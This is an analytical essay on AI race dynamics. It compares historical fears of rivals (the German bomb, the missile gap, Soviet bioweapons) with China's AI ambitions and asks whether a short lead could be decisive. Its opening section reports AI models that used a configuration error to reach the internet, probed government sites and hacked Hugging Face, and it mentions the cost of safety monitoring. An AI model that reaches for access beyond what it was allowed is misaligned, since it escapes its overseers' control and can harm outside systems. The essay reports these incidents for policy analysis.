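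OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. This is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for success. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many tasks involving Astra had to wait until they met stricter security rules, and OpenAI moved safety work to the new systems first. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted that Anthropic saw no need to slow down.

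A second pause followed in September because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that OpenAI said on 23 October it had resumed reinforcement learning on its most advanced models, now without internet access.

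The pauses show that a company in a close race can stop without waiting for its rival, but both were short and partial. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued during the first. Both pauses also came after something had gone wrong, when OpenAI had its reputation to protect. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) described pressure on AI companies from lawmakers and technical experts to slow down. A company that pauses in these circumstances may still cut corners when there has been no public accident.

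OpenAI did not present stopping alone as a lasting answer. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that the world should start building tools to coordinate the pace "across labs and across countries". President Trump took the opposite view in September, when, Condon reports, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He accused others of wanting to stop American progress because the country was so far ahead of China, and promised to keep that lead. Trump wanted to defend the lead by keeping up the pace, whereas Aschenbrenner had wanted to use part of it for safety.

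### Does safety cost speed?

If precautions don't slow development, a competitor that is behind gains nothing by cutting them. Abiri argues against what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", giving up safety rules to win the race. He says clear rules reduce uncertainty and often speed up innovation, while unclear liability paralyses companies. American officials have claimed the opposite. Vice President Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off".

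Much of the research Abiri draws on concerns pollution. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules can lead firms to innovations that partly or fully repay the cost of complying. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that such rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. Abiri adds that environmental standards helped to create Tesla and BYD rather than destroying the car industry. This is good evidence that rules need not ruin an industry, but it is much less informative about a race in which a few months may decide who is ahead.

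OpenAI's experience suggests the opposite. It wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models being monitored.

The monitoring cost would not set a company back far. Suppose OpenAI had to pay an extra 20 percent on all its computing. If its computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumed in his model of racing laboratories, it would make up the difference in about seven weeks, and the delay would happen only once. If two companies were nearly level, though, a seven-week delay could still change which one leads.

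Accidents also cause delays. NASA flew no crew for more than twenty months after the Apollo fire, and the Soviet Union flew none for eighteen months after Komarov's death. NASA still met its deadline in July 1969. Suppose precautions take seven weeks and an accident would stop work for twenty months. A competitor that cared only about speed should then take the precautions if they lower the chance of an accident by more than about 8 percentage points. If an accident would stop work for only two weeks, the precautions would take more time than they could save, and the competitor would need another reason to take them.

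## How often was the feared rival really close?

The usual argument for racing assumes that the rival is close and will not stop. Governments have to judge this while the other side hides its work, and they often learn the truth much later, from captured papers, satellite photographs or defectors. The table compares five such judgements. Historians know how the German and Soviet cases turned out, but the evidence on AI is still coming in.

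| Case | What people feared | What the rival was doing | What the fear led to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Molecular manufacturing, about 2000 | A secret Chinese assembler | Ordinary nanotechnology research | Articles and a few studies |
| German atomic bomb, 1939–45 | A bomb in Hitler's hands first | Small reactor experiments | The Manhattan Project |
| "Missile gap", 1957–61 | Hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles | Four operational launch pads | Part of a large American build-up |
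| Soviet biological weapons, 1972–92 | Some cheating on a treaty | A programme employing tens of thousands | Little, until a defector spoke |
| AI, to December 2026 | A Chinese race to superintelligence | Companies chase general AI; the state mostly promotes AI's use | Bigger military budgets and a case against slowing down |

### A secret assembler in China

The boldest claim about a nanotechnology rival was that China already had a molecular assembler by 2000. It came from Lev Navrozov, a Russian translator and polemicist who moved to the United States in 1972 and spent decades warning that the West was too naive to survive. The blog post *Chinese MNT Weaponry* describes his articles about Chinese "post-nuclear" superweapons in seven fields. Navrozov seems to have inferred that the assembler existed from the fact that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had completed a study of nanobiotechnology,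 which is ordinary research in the larger of the two fields called nanotechnology.

He also made an argument that needed no evidence about China. He thought it was safer to assume that Drexler was right about assemblers, because if the West wrongly assumed the opposite, China could destroy it or make it surrender. This argument assumes that racing has no downsides. It would also justify a race for any weapon that somebody can describe, whatever the rival is doing.

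People who looked at budgets found nothing like what Navrozov described. Gubrud, who feared a nanotechnology arms race more than almost anyone, said in 1997 that none existed yet. In 2005 Altmann found that the United States was spending four to ten times as much on military nanotechnology as the rest of the world combined. Most of the uses he surveyed were at least ten years away.

Other countries did follow. Clunan, Rodine-Hardy and colleagues (2014), in *Nanotechnology in a Globalized World*, counted more than sixty that had set up national nanotechnology programmes since 2001. Chinese government support had grown by an estimated 30 to 45 percent a year since 2004. Vladimir Putin spoke of a new high-tech arms race in which Russia needed an "innovation army". But this was a contest in materials, electronics and medicine. The United States still led on the available data, which Clunan and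 colleagues thought poor. They also considered nanotechnology unlikely to provide new weapons of mass destruction. Kosal (2014), in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology*, wrote that the promised new class of weapons "remains to be realized", and attributed talk of self-replicating assemblers to the hyperbole of the 1980s and 1990s.

Surveys of this kind can't rule out a secret laboratory. The record since 2000 comes closer, because a state with assemblers would hardly have spent 25 years buying its best computer chips abroad. The fear has persisted anyway. The Washington Times (2023) covered a report on Chinese nanorobots that might one day cause blackouts. The report cited a 2021 Chinese paper about using "molecular communication" to attack networks. That paper is better evidence of interest than Navrozov had, but it discusses a possible attack and is far from showing that a weapon exists.

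No government started a crash programme out of fear of a rival's assembler. The people who had that fear held very little power, so the nanotechnology debate shows how easily such a fear can arise, but not how a state would act on it.

### Why molecular manufacturing did not arrive

Phoenix's 2003 forecast, in the article republished by the Kurzweil Library, ranged from 2013 to 2033. As of December 2026, nobody has announced a working assembler or nanofactory, though seven years of that range remain.

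Phoenix expected development to become a priority "within a few years". He thought a successful programme might cost billions of dollars in 2003 but perhaps only $100 million a decade later, when laboratories around the world would be building one. He called the technology inevitable, partly because it would be so useful that no military would hesitate.

Militaries hesitated, even though molecular manufacturing would have been useful to them, because most scientific advisers did not believe it could work. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems might be. It recommended funding experiments that might settle the matter, a sensible response to the doubt but a far smaller effort than the Manhattan Project.

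Money was one obstacle, and another was that the first assembler would have to be built with other tools. The tip of a scanning probe microscope can pick up and place single atoms. At one atom per second, a single tip would take about 32 years to build one of Drexler's billion-atom machines. A thousand tips could do it in about 12 days, but if only one placement in a million went wrong, the machine would still contain about a thousand errors.

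Designing proteins, the route Drexler recommended in 1986, went much better. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester built an artificial molecular machine that links amino acids in a set order, as a ribosome does, but it took hours to add each one, while a ribosome adds several per second.

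This work has mostly led towards medicines, vaccines and enzymes, which are worth having whether or not anyone builds an assembler. That probably explains part of the delay. A chipmaker can sell each generation of smaller transistors to fund the next, but nobody would buy a partly built assembler. AI has already made protein design much faster, so the later end of Phoenix's range is still possible. But a state that had begun racing in 2003 for fear of a rival would have raced for more than twenty years without an actual rival.

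### The German atomic bomb

The people who feared a German atomic bomb had much better reasons. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Germany had first-rate physicists, including Werner Heisenberg, and it controlled the uranium mines of occupied Czechoslovakia. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to inform President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling Czech uranium. The physicist Leo Szilard had drafted most of it. By 1942 some leaders of the American project thought the Germans might be as much as a year ahead.

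All of this was evidence of what Germany could do, but it gave little idea of what Germany had decided. In 1942 Germany decided against a full-scale effort to build a bomb. The army, which had sponsored uranium research since the start of the war, concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the outcome and handed most of the work back to civilian scientists. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, met Heisenberg that June and soon took the same view. From then on Germany funded modest reactor experiments. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed some 125,000 people at its peak, while Germany spent roughly a thousandth as much.

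By early 1944 British intelligence had worked out that the German nuclear effort was small. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted proof. He had some reason to, since he was hiding whole towns of workers himself, and a lack of evidence might only have meant that the Germans were equally good at secrecy. In late 1943 he had helped set up the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies across Europe looking for German nuclear work.

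In November 1944, the Alsos mission's scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, and his team found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of Heisenberg's closest colleagues, in Strasbourg. The papers convinced Goudsmit that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. The following April, the mission reached Heisenberg's last experimental reactor, which was in a cellar cut into the rock at Haigerloch and had never sustained a chain reaction.

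The American project did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined it because of Germany, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944. He later said that the most common reason his colleagues stayed was curiosity about whether the bomb would work, while others hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan or worried about their careers. Roosevelt and Churchill had already agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb against Japan. In his book *Alsos* (1947), Goudsmit recalled telling an army officer it was good that the Germans had no bomb, because the Americans would not have to use theirs, and the officer replied that if the Americans had such a weapon, they would use it.

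The United States tested its first atomic bomb ten weeks after Germany surrendered. Starting the project was reasonable given what anyone knew in 1941, even though Germany turned out to be far behind. Continuing it was a separate decision, which fear of Germany can't explain after November 1944. The project had acquired other purposes by then, and its success set off the Soviet crash programme.

### The missile gap

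In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile, and in October it used the same rocket to launch Sputnik. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence estimated in 1958 that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles in the early 1960s, far more than the United States planned to have by then.

Two years later the agencies disagreed about how many missiles the Soviets would have on launchers in mid-1961. The Air Force expected about 200, the CIA about 150, and the Army and Navy about 50. American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960, and by September 1961 they had covered enough of it for the agencies to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviets had four operational pads, all at Plesetsk in the north, besides a few used for tests. Even the Army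 and Navy's forecast had been about twelve times too high, and the missile gap was in America's favour.

Before the satellites, analysts could not count Soviet missiles, so they estimated how many Soviet factories could make if the country tried hard. But the first Soviet missile was enormous and took hours to prepare for launch, so Soviet leaders built very few and waited for a better design. The US Air Force, which gave the highest estimates, also ran most of the American missile programme and stood to gain from high estimates.

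Khrushchev had encouraged the Americans to overestimate Soviet strength, which worked until they found out the truth. A rival's boasts are therefore poor evidence of how close it is, even though they sound like admissions.

John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there wasn't one, but the administration still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara said in 1967 that the United States would not have built so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. Pressure from Congress and the Air Force also pushed the number up, so it's hard to say how many of the missiles were due to the false estimates. Khrushchev, now facing a real and growing disadvantage, put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, and many historians think he did so partly to reduce that disadvantage.

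### The programme that almost nobody suspected

With biological weapons, the United States made the opposite mistake, underestimating its rival. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing or stockpiling such weapons but required no inspections. Within about two years the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines but also hid a large part of a new weapons programme.

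Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height in the late 1980s. The programme prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. He said one plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in less than a year.

Western governments did have warnings. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. American officials suspected a leak, and in the 1980s the United States formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, an explanation that some respected American scientists found plausible. President Yeltsin finally admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

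The West had no idea of the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program until October 1989, seventeen years after the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Satellites had settled the argument about missiles in about a year, but they were little help here, because from above a plant that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccines or pesticides. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, is the fullest history.

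Many people inside the Soviet programme thought they were behind. Alibek believed that the American renunciation was a trick and that the United States had a secret programme. He changed his mind only when he toured the old American sites in December 1991 and found them abandoned or converted to other work. The Soviet Union had thus spent two decades racing a competitor that had dropped out in 1969 and was barely aware of the race.

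It's hard to say whether more fear would have made the United States safer. The country had stopped routine smallpox vaccination in 1972, so it would have been poorly protected if the Soviet Union had used the smallpox it was making. But if the US government had known the full truth in 1980, it might have restarted its own biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union never used its biological weapons in a war, and the best-documented deaths they caused were those of Soviet citizens in Sverdlovsk.

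### Is China racing for superintelligence?

Whether China is a close rival in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends on what people mean by "AGI" and whom they mean by "China". *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, by Zilan Qian, recommends settling both before asking how seriously China takes AGI. A Shanghai bar calls itself the AGI Bar, for example, but its name is not evidence of national policy. The question also needs separate answers for the government and for companies.

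Several American specialists think the Chinese government wants something other than superintelligence. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI and wanted to put AI to use. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese developers have taken a different direction partly because of this policy and partly because of the constraints on their industry. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* agrees that the two countries have different goals.

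The published plans largely fit this view. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, counted 52 mentions of AI in the five-year plan released in March, about five times as many as in the previous one. The most prominent target is to spread AI through 90 percent of the economy by 2030. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that AI is now "far and away" the technology China's leaders care about most, but that they see it as an aid to manufacturing, science and everything else. He said Americans interpret each new result as a step toward AGI, while the Chinese leadership has no such endpoint in mind.

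Some evidence, however, suggests that China is pursuing advanced AI. MERICS's *China aims for self-reliance in AI, with Wendy Chang and Antonia Hmaidi* reports that Xi Jinping used a Politburo session in April 2025 to call for a nationwide mobilisation towards self-reliance in AI. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes a policy text that encourages work on "pathways" towards AGI. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the city's projects as part of "China's march to general AI".

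The Wuhan developers think that AI exposed to the whole range of real human activity will eventually become general, and that using it improves it. Qian finds that Chinese scientists tend to hold a similar view, expecting human-level intelligence to develop through robots and contact with the physical world. If they are right, the 90 percent target is also a route to AGI, and Americans who look only for giant data centres will miss it. But progress through factories would be slow, while people in Washington fear a sudden leap that leaves everyone else helpless.

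The evidence for a race is stronger among the companies, and it has grown. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting showing that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, is committed to building AGI. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese developers trying to catch up in recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Jacquesthibs suspects that Chinese firms now believe in human-level AI but not yet in anything far beyond it.

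Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who calls himself an outlier, told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. He said these firms see themselves as fast followers that can leave the hard work on alignment and security to the Americans and copy the results.

VandeHei estimates that the best Chinese models are about half a year behind the American ones, with a fraction of the investment, though he admits that nobody can measure the gap well. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says Chinese experts put Huawei's chips about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Chinese developers still train their most advanced models largely on foreign chips, which they access through partners abroad. This dependence makes a secret Chinese crash programme harder to run, since it would have to take scarce chips from companies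 that would notice the loss.

Half a year behind is still very close, much closer than Germany was in 1944. But the size of a follower's gap is little guide to what it would do without a leader. If American companies paused, the Chinese ones might overtake them within months, or they might slow down because they had nothing to copy.

For most of 2026, Chinese officials gave little sign of fearing superintelligence. When American warnings about AI destroying humanity grew louder in September, China dismissed them as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that month about "cognitive warfare" and threats to the political system. VandeHei concluded that the regime worried mainly about AI turning against it.

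In July, after OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, blamed the accident on America's lack of attention to safety (钟言, 2026, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*). It described loss of control as a risk that more and more people consider real, but ruled out refusing to develop AI as an answer. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, told 张 (2026), in *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, that the AI safety framework China issued in September also names loss of control as a risk.

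On 16 November, *Qiushi* printed *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay on the practical problems of governing AI worldwide. The essay warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It said that in an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that people did not expect and could even threaten human survival. Jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan knows of no stronger language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, but that some readers may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

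The rest of the essay makes more familiar points. It attacks unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs, and argues that industry should have room to experiment within firm safety limits. It proposes that states build trust by cooperating on less sensitive matters, such as disaster relief and public health. The essay does not call for slower development.

The passage on human survival can be read as a sign of either restraint or racing. A government that fears losing control of AI has a reason to prefer shared restraint, as in the stag hunt. But a government that starts to believe in an intelligence explosion may also start to believe that AI could give it a decisive military lead. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Qian quotes, was glad in December 2025 that China did not seem convinced of AGI's importance, because he thought a government convinced late might do something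 dangerous. The *Qiushi* essay dwells on the danger and doesn't mention a decisive military lead, so it is slightly better evidence for restraint.

American companies have used the fear of China to ask for government money. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir and Scale AI lobbied for increases by pointing to China, and both won large contracts. Scale's Alexandr Wang warned members of Congress that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. VandeHei's account puts China's spending at a fraction of America's. The two claims seem hard to reconcile, though they may be counting different things.

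Fear of a rival has also become a reason not to slow down. Thompson often hears the argument that America can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't. He has noticed that the people who make it tend to begin by saying they are not experts on China.

On the evidence so far, several Chinese companies are racing to build more general AI and are close behind, so the claim that nobody in China wants AGI is now wrong. The Chinese state strongly backs AI as a whole but has not visibly committed itself to reaching superintelligence first, and nobody has yet shown that it is running a Manhattan Project for AGI.

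### Why these cases don't give a rate

In three of the four older cases, the feared rival was much further away than people thought. That count gives governments no basis for discounting such fears by three-quarters, because nobody chose the cases at random. The missile gap is famous because it was a mistake. When a fear turns out to be correct, people remember it as good intelligence or as part of the weapon's history.

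For the Soviets, the Manhattan Project was such a case. In April 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young physicist serving in the Soviet air force, wrote to Stalin that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and guessed that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb. He had hardly more evidence than Navrozov, but he was right. American intelligence later underestimated the Soviets. In the summer of 1949 it still thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in the middle of 1953, but the Soviets tested one that August. Adding these two cases makes three exaggerated fears out of six, though another historian could choose a list that gave almost any fraction.

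Analysts overestimated rivals when they could see what a rival was able to build and assumed that it was building it, as with German physics and Soviet rocket factories. They underestimated biological weapons programmes, where the work could be hidden inside an ordinary industry. Both mistakes are possible with AI. Foreign analysts can estimate how many chips China has and see its larger data centres from orbit, and they may assume that all that capacity is being used to race to superintelligence. It is much harder to see what a company trains inside those data centres, and a better training method can spread through a laboratory without any change visible to satellites.

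## Would getting there first settle the matter?

How much a close rival matters depends on what the winner gets. If the first state to build assemblers or superintelligence could disarm everyone else, a rival half a year behind would be a serious worry. If others would soon catch up and could defend themselves in the meantime, coming second would be a setback but not a catastrophe. Drexler and Gubrud agreed about most of what assemblers could do, but disagreed about how much of an advantage the first state to build them would have.

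### The leading force

In 1986 Drexler called whoever develops assemblers first the "leading force", presumably an organisation controlled by one government or several. He expected it to gain a "temporary but overwhelming military advantage". He thought that with assemblers or advanced AI, a lag of a single day could be fatal. He expected the leading force to stop anyone from catching up if it doubted that it would win an arms race. After that, its enemies would have only what they could secretly gather inside territory it policed.

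Drexler wanted the democracies to be the leading force. In *First-Stage Nanoproducts and Nanoweaponry*, Anissimov quotes the writer Ed Regis's explanation that nanotechnology was coming whether or not Drexler helped, so it was crucial that a free country invent it.

The lead was meant to gain time. Dangerous replicators would be much simpler to design than defences against them, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system, so even a careful leader would for a time be able to build the replicators but not the defences. Drexler wanted a lead "comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution", because a leader that thought it might lose could panic. He suggested extending the lead by destroying the records of how the first assemblers were made, but admitted that this would only delay others.

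In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud accepted that a state with a large enough lead might disarm all its rivals, perhaps with few casualties, but he didn't think any state would get that far ahead. He expected a serious race to begin only when assemblers were perhaps five years' work away, and thought each extra year of lead would cost much more than the last. A state that spent a fortune would be a few years ahead at most, and countries that couldn't afford a Manhattan Project might not be far behind it. He thought nuclear weapons would still deter an attack until the new machines were very refined, and doubted that politicians would dare to attack even then.

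But Gubrud also thought that rivals' fear of such a lead was "the most compelling reason to expect a nanotechnic arms race". On his view, the race could happen even if a decisive lead were impossible. A government that shares his scepticism can't be sure that its rival does too.

### What a decisive advantage takes

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, "decisive strategic advantage", meaning an advantage large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by pimpale, traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people could design still cleverer ones.

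People in AI use similar phrases. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", and Aschenbrenner of a "decisive economic and military advantage". *Counter-considerations on AI Arms Races* treats both as equivalent to Bostrom's term. That seems doubtful, at least for Amodei's phrase, because the United States has had robust military superiority over most of the world since 1991 without being able to rule it.

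Bostrom compared the length of the lead with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that transition takes days or weeks, the leader will probably finish it before anyone else starts. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. If it takes months, either could happen.

A decisive advantage requires more than a long enough lead. The leader must also turn the technology into usable power before the lead runs out, and must be willing to use that power or credibly threaten to. Bostrom doubted that human governments would be as willing as an AI might be. He observed that a state will not usually risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of making it ten times larger, even though its expected territory would be the same either way.

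### Forty-nine months alone with the bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. For the 49 months in between, only the United States had atomic weapons.

The United States had very few atomic bombs in the first years after the war. The historian David Alan Rosenberg, in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), counted nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. The military stored them in parts, and a team of 39 needed two days to assemble one. In 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied the plan for an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. But it did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, or the Soviet army to lose the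 ability to advance into Western Europe.

The monopoly helped to end the war with Japan, and it let the United States bring most of its army home while still promising to defend Western Europe. But Secretary of State James Byrnes, who hoped it would make the Soviets easier to deal with, gained nothing from it at the London talks of September 1945. The monopoly did not prevent the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or the blockade of West Berlin that June. Truman sent bombers to Britain during the blockade, but they could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin never attacked the airlift and gave up the blockade in May 1949. Historians disagree about how much the bomb influenced him, since the airlift was working anyway.

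Some Americans wanted to use the atomic monopoly while it lasted. General Groves wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's bomb programme before it became a threat. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union. Truman rejected preventive war, which he called a weapon of dictators. There were also practical objections. NSC-68, a policy paper of April 1950, judged that an atomic attack would not make the Kremlin give in, and that Soviet forces could still take most or all of Eurasia. Before the Soviet test, there had also seemed to be no hurry, because American intelligence thought the first Soviet bomb was years away.

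An online discussion of *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* raises the question of how much the United States lost by ignoring von Neumann. Perhaps the country lost nothing. If Harmon's committee was right, a preventive war would have killed millions of people and probably let the Soviet army take Western Europe.

The monopoly therefore met only one of the three conditions, a long lead. It is weaker evidence about will than it looks, because nobody can tell what a government that couldn't win would have done if it could. The years just afterwards are more informative. In 1950 the United States had about 300 warheads and the Soviet Union about five, so the American advantage in usable weapons was much larger than it had ever been during the monopoly. Truman still did not attack. This supports Gubrud's doubts about politicians' nerve, though Soviet troops could still have overrun Western Europe.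 But the Soviets could hardly have relied on American restraint, since, as Gubrud points out, the American military spent the 1950s prepared to launch a massive first strike if a major war looked inevitable.

The Americans at least found out quickly that their monopoly was over. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how weather aircraft with paper filters collected radioactive samples after the Soviet test. Some senior officials still refused to believe it until they saw more evidence. According to the article, an AI breakthrough would probably produce no equivalent signal.

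### How far ahead is the United States in AI?

Most estimates put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

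In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models at front-end coding, the part of programming that produces what users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that this upset the assumption that American models were six to 12 months ahead. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly less capable than the newest American models at cyber tasks. More recently, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that the gap between Chinese and American models could reach nine months, partly because of export controls.

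Other estimates use percentages, which make the gap look smaller:

- Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent in April, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).
- Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).
- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported around 3 percent in October and called it the lowest on record, although Stanford's figure was already lower.

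These figures can't all come from the same measure, and none of them says how long the last few percent would take to close.

Months are easier to interpret, but they also depend on the method. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that models arrive in jumps, so the follower's score rarely matches any earlier score of the leader's. An analyst has to use the leader's next model above that score, use the next one below, or fit smooth curves to both sides. Epoch AI's own figures can give two different lags. Its index has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since September 2024, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been eight points behind the best closed ones since January 2026. At that rate, eight points is nearly seven months of progress, yet Epoch AI measures the lag at four months. Both figures can be right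 if the leaders have recently jumped ahead.

These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. If an American or Chinese company has a much better model that it keeps to itself, the true gap could be quite different.

### Could a few months be enough?

A four-month lag for open models suggests that ordinary leads in AI don't last, which is the first of Abiri's three objections to giving up safety rules for speed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British institute put the gap for open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Followers may also be learning directly from the leaders through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The American science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models.

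If that accounts for much of China's progress, the measured gap partly reflects how fast a follower can copy a released model. A leader that stopped releasing its best models might pull further ahead. But it would still have to keep its secrets, and Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

The argument that a short lead could be decisive starts from the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. Suppose A is six months ahead of B when its AI begins to make research ten times as fast. By the time B reaches the same point, A has made what would once have been five years of progress. With an eightfold speed-up, the six months would be equivalent to four years, about as long as the nuclear monopoly lasted. With a hundredfold speed-up, they would be equivalent to 50 years. Drexler had imagined a more extreme version, in which automated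 engineers work a million times faster than people and give the leading force a million years of progress in one year.

Some people take the prospect of a tenfold speedup in technological progress seriously. Rendall and his co-authors quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of progress in a decade is likely if companies keep scaling up AI without an agreement to slow down.

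The sum assumes that the speed-up is sudden. If it comes gradually, B's slightly older AI will be speeding up B's research too. Faster thinking also doesn't make experiments run faster when computing power is the bottleneck. And B is still only six months behind on the calendar, so if progress later slows down for everyone, B reaches the same level six months after A, much as the second state in Gubrud's assembler race catches up once the first runs out of material. A would then have about six months to use its advantage, even if the advantage were enormous.

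### From software to military power

A could easily spend those six months waiting for factories. Rendall and colleagues note the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before anyone can use them. The American government chose the design for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. Wartime production can be much faster, and AI might greatly shorten the design work, but somebody still has to build the equipment and train people to use it.

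Delay doesn't shorten a lead if it affects both sides equally. Suppose new weapons take two years to build. A's would enter service after 24 months and B's after 30, so A would still be six months ahead. But the delay gives B two years of warning. B can watch A's factories, disperse its missiles and build more warheads, which is much cheaper than matching A's weapons. It could also attack while A is still building.

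With assemblers, this delay might almost disappear, because the technology would build its own factories. Anissimov calculates that one tabletop nanofactory could multiply into 200 million in about 18 days, and that together they could make 2.3 billion tonnes of products a year, more than the world's annual steel production. He admits that high demands for power and materials would slow early models. Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects* suggests that even a leak-proof missile shield would be practical for a defender with far better technology and a thousandfold cost advantage. Drexler's claim that a single day could be fatal makes some sense in that world, but much less for AI alone, where a fully automated industry might still need about a year to double.

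Cyberattacks are the main exception, since they need no factory. The American lead also seems to be larger than average in this area, judging by the tests of Kimi K3. But a country would still have its missiles after losing its power grid. To win outright, an attacker would have to disable the systems that control those missiles, and it couldn't be sure it had succeeded until the victim tried to launch.

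A six-month lead therefore looks too short to be decisive against a nuclear power, unless AI greatly speeds up research and the results work without much new hardware. Neither condition is impossible. A lead that short could still be decisive against a weaker state.

### Leads that reassure and leads that alarm

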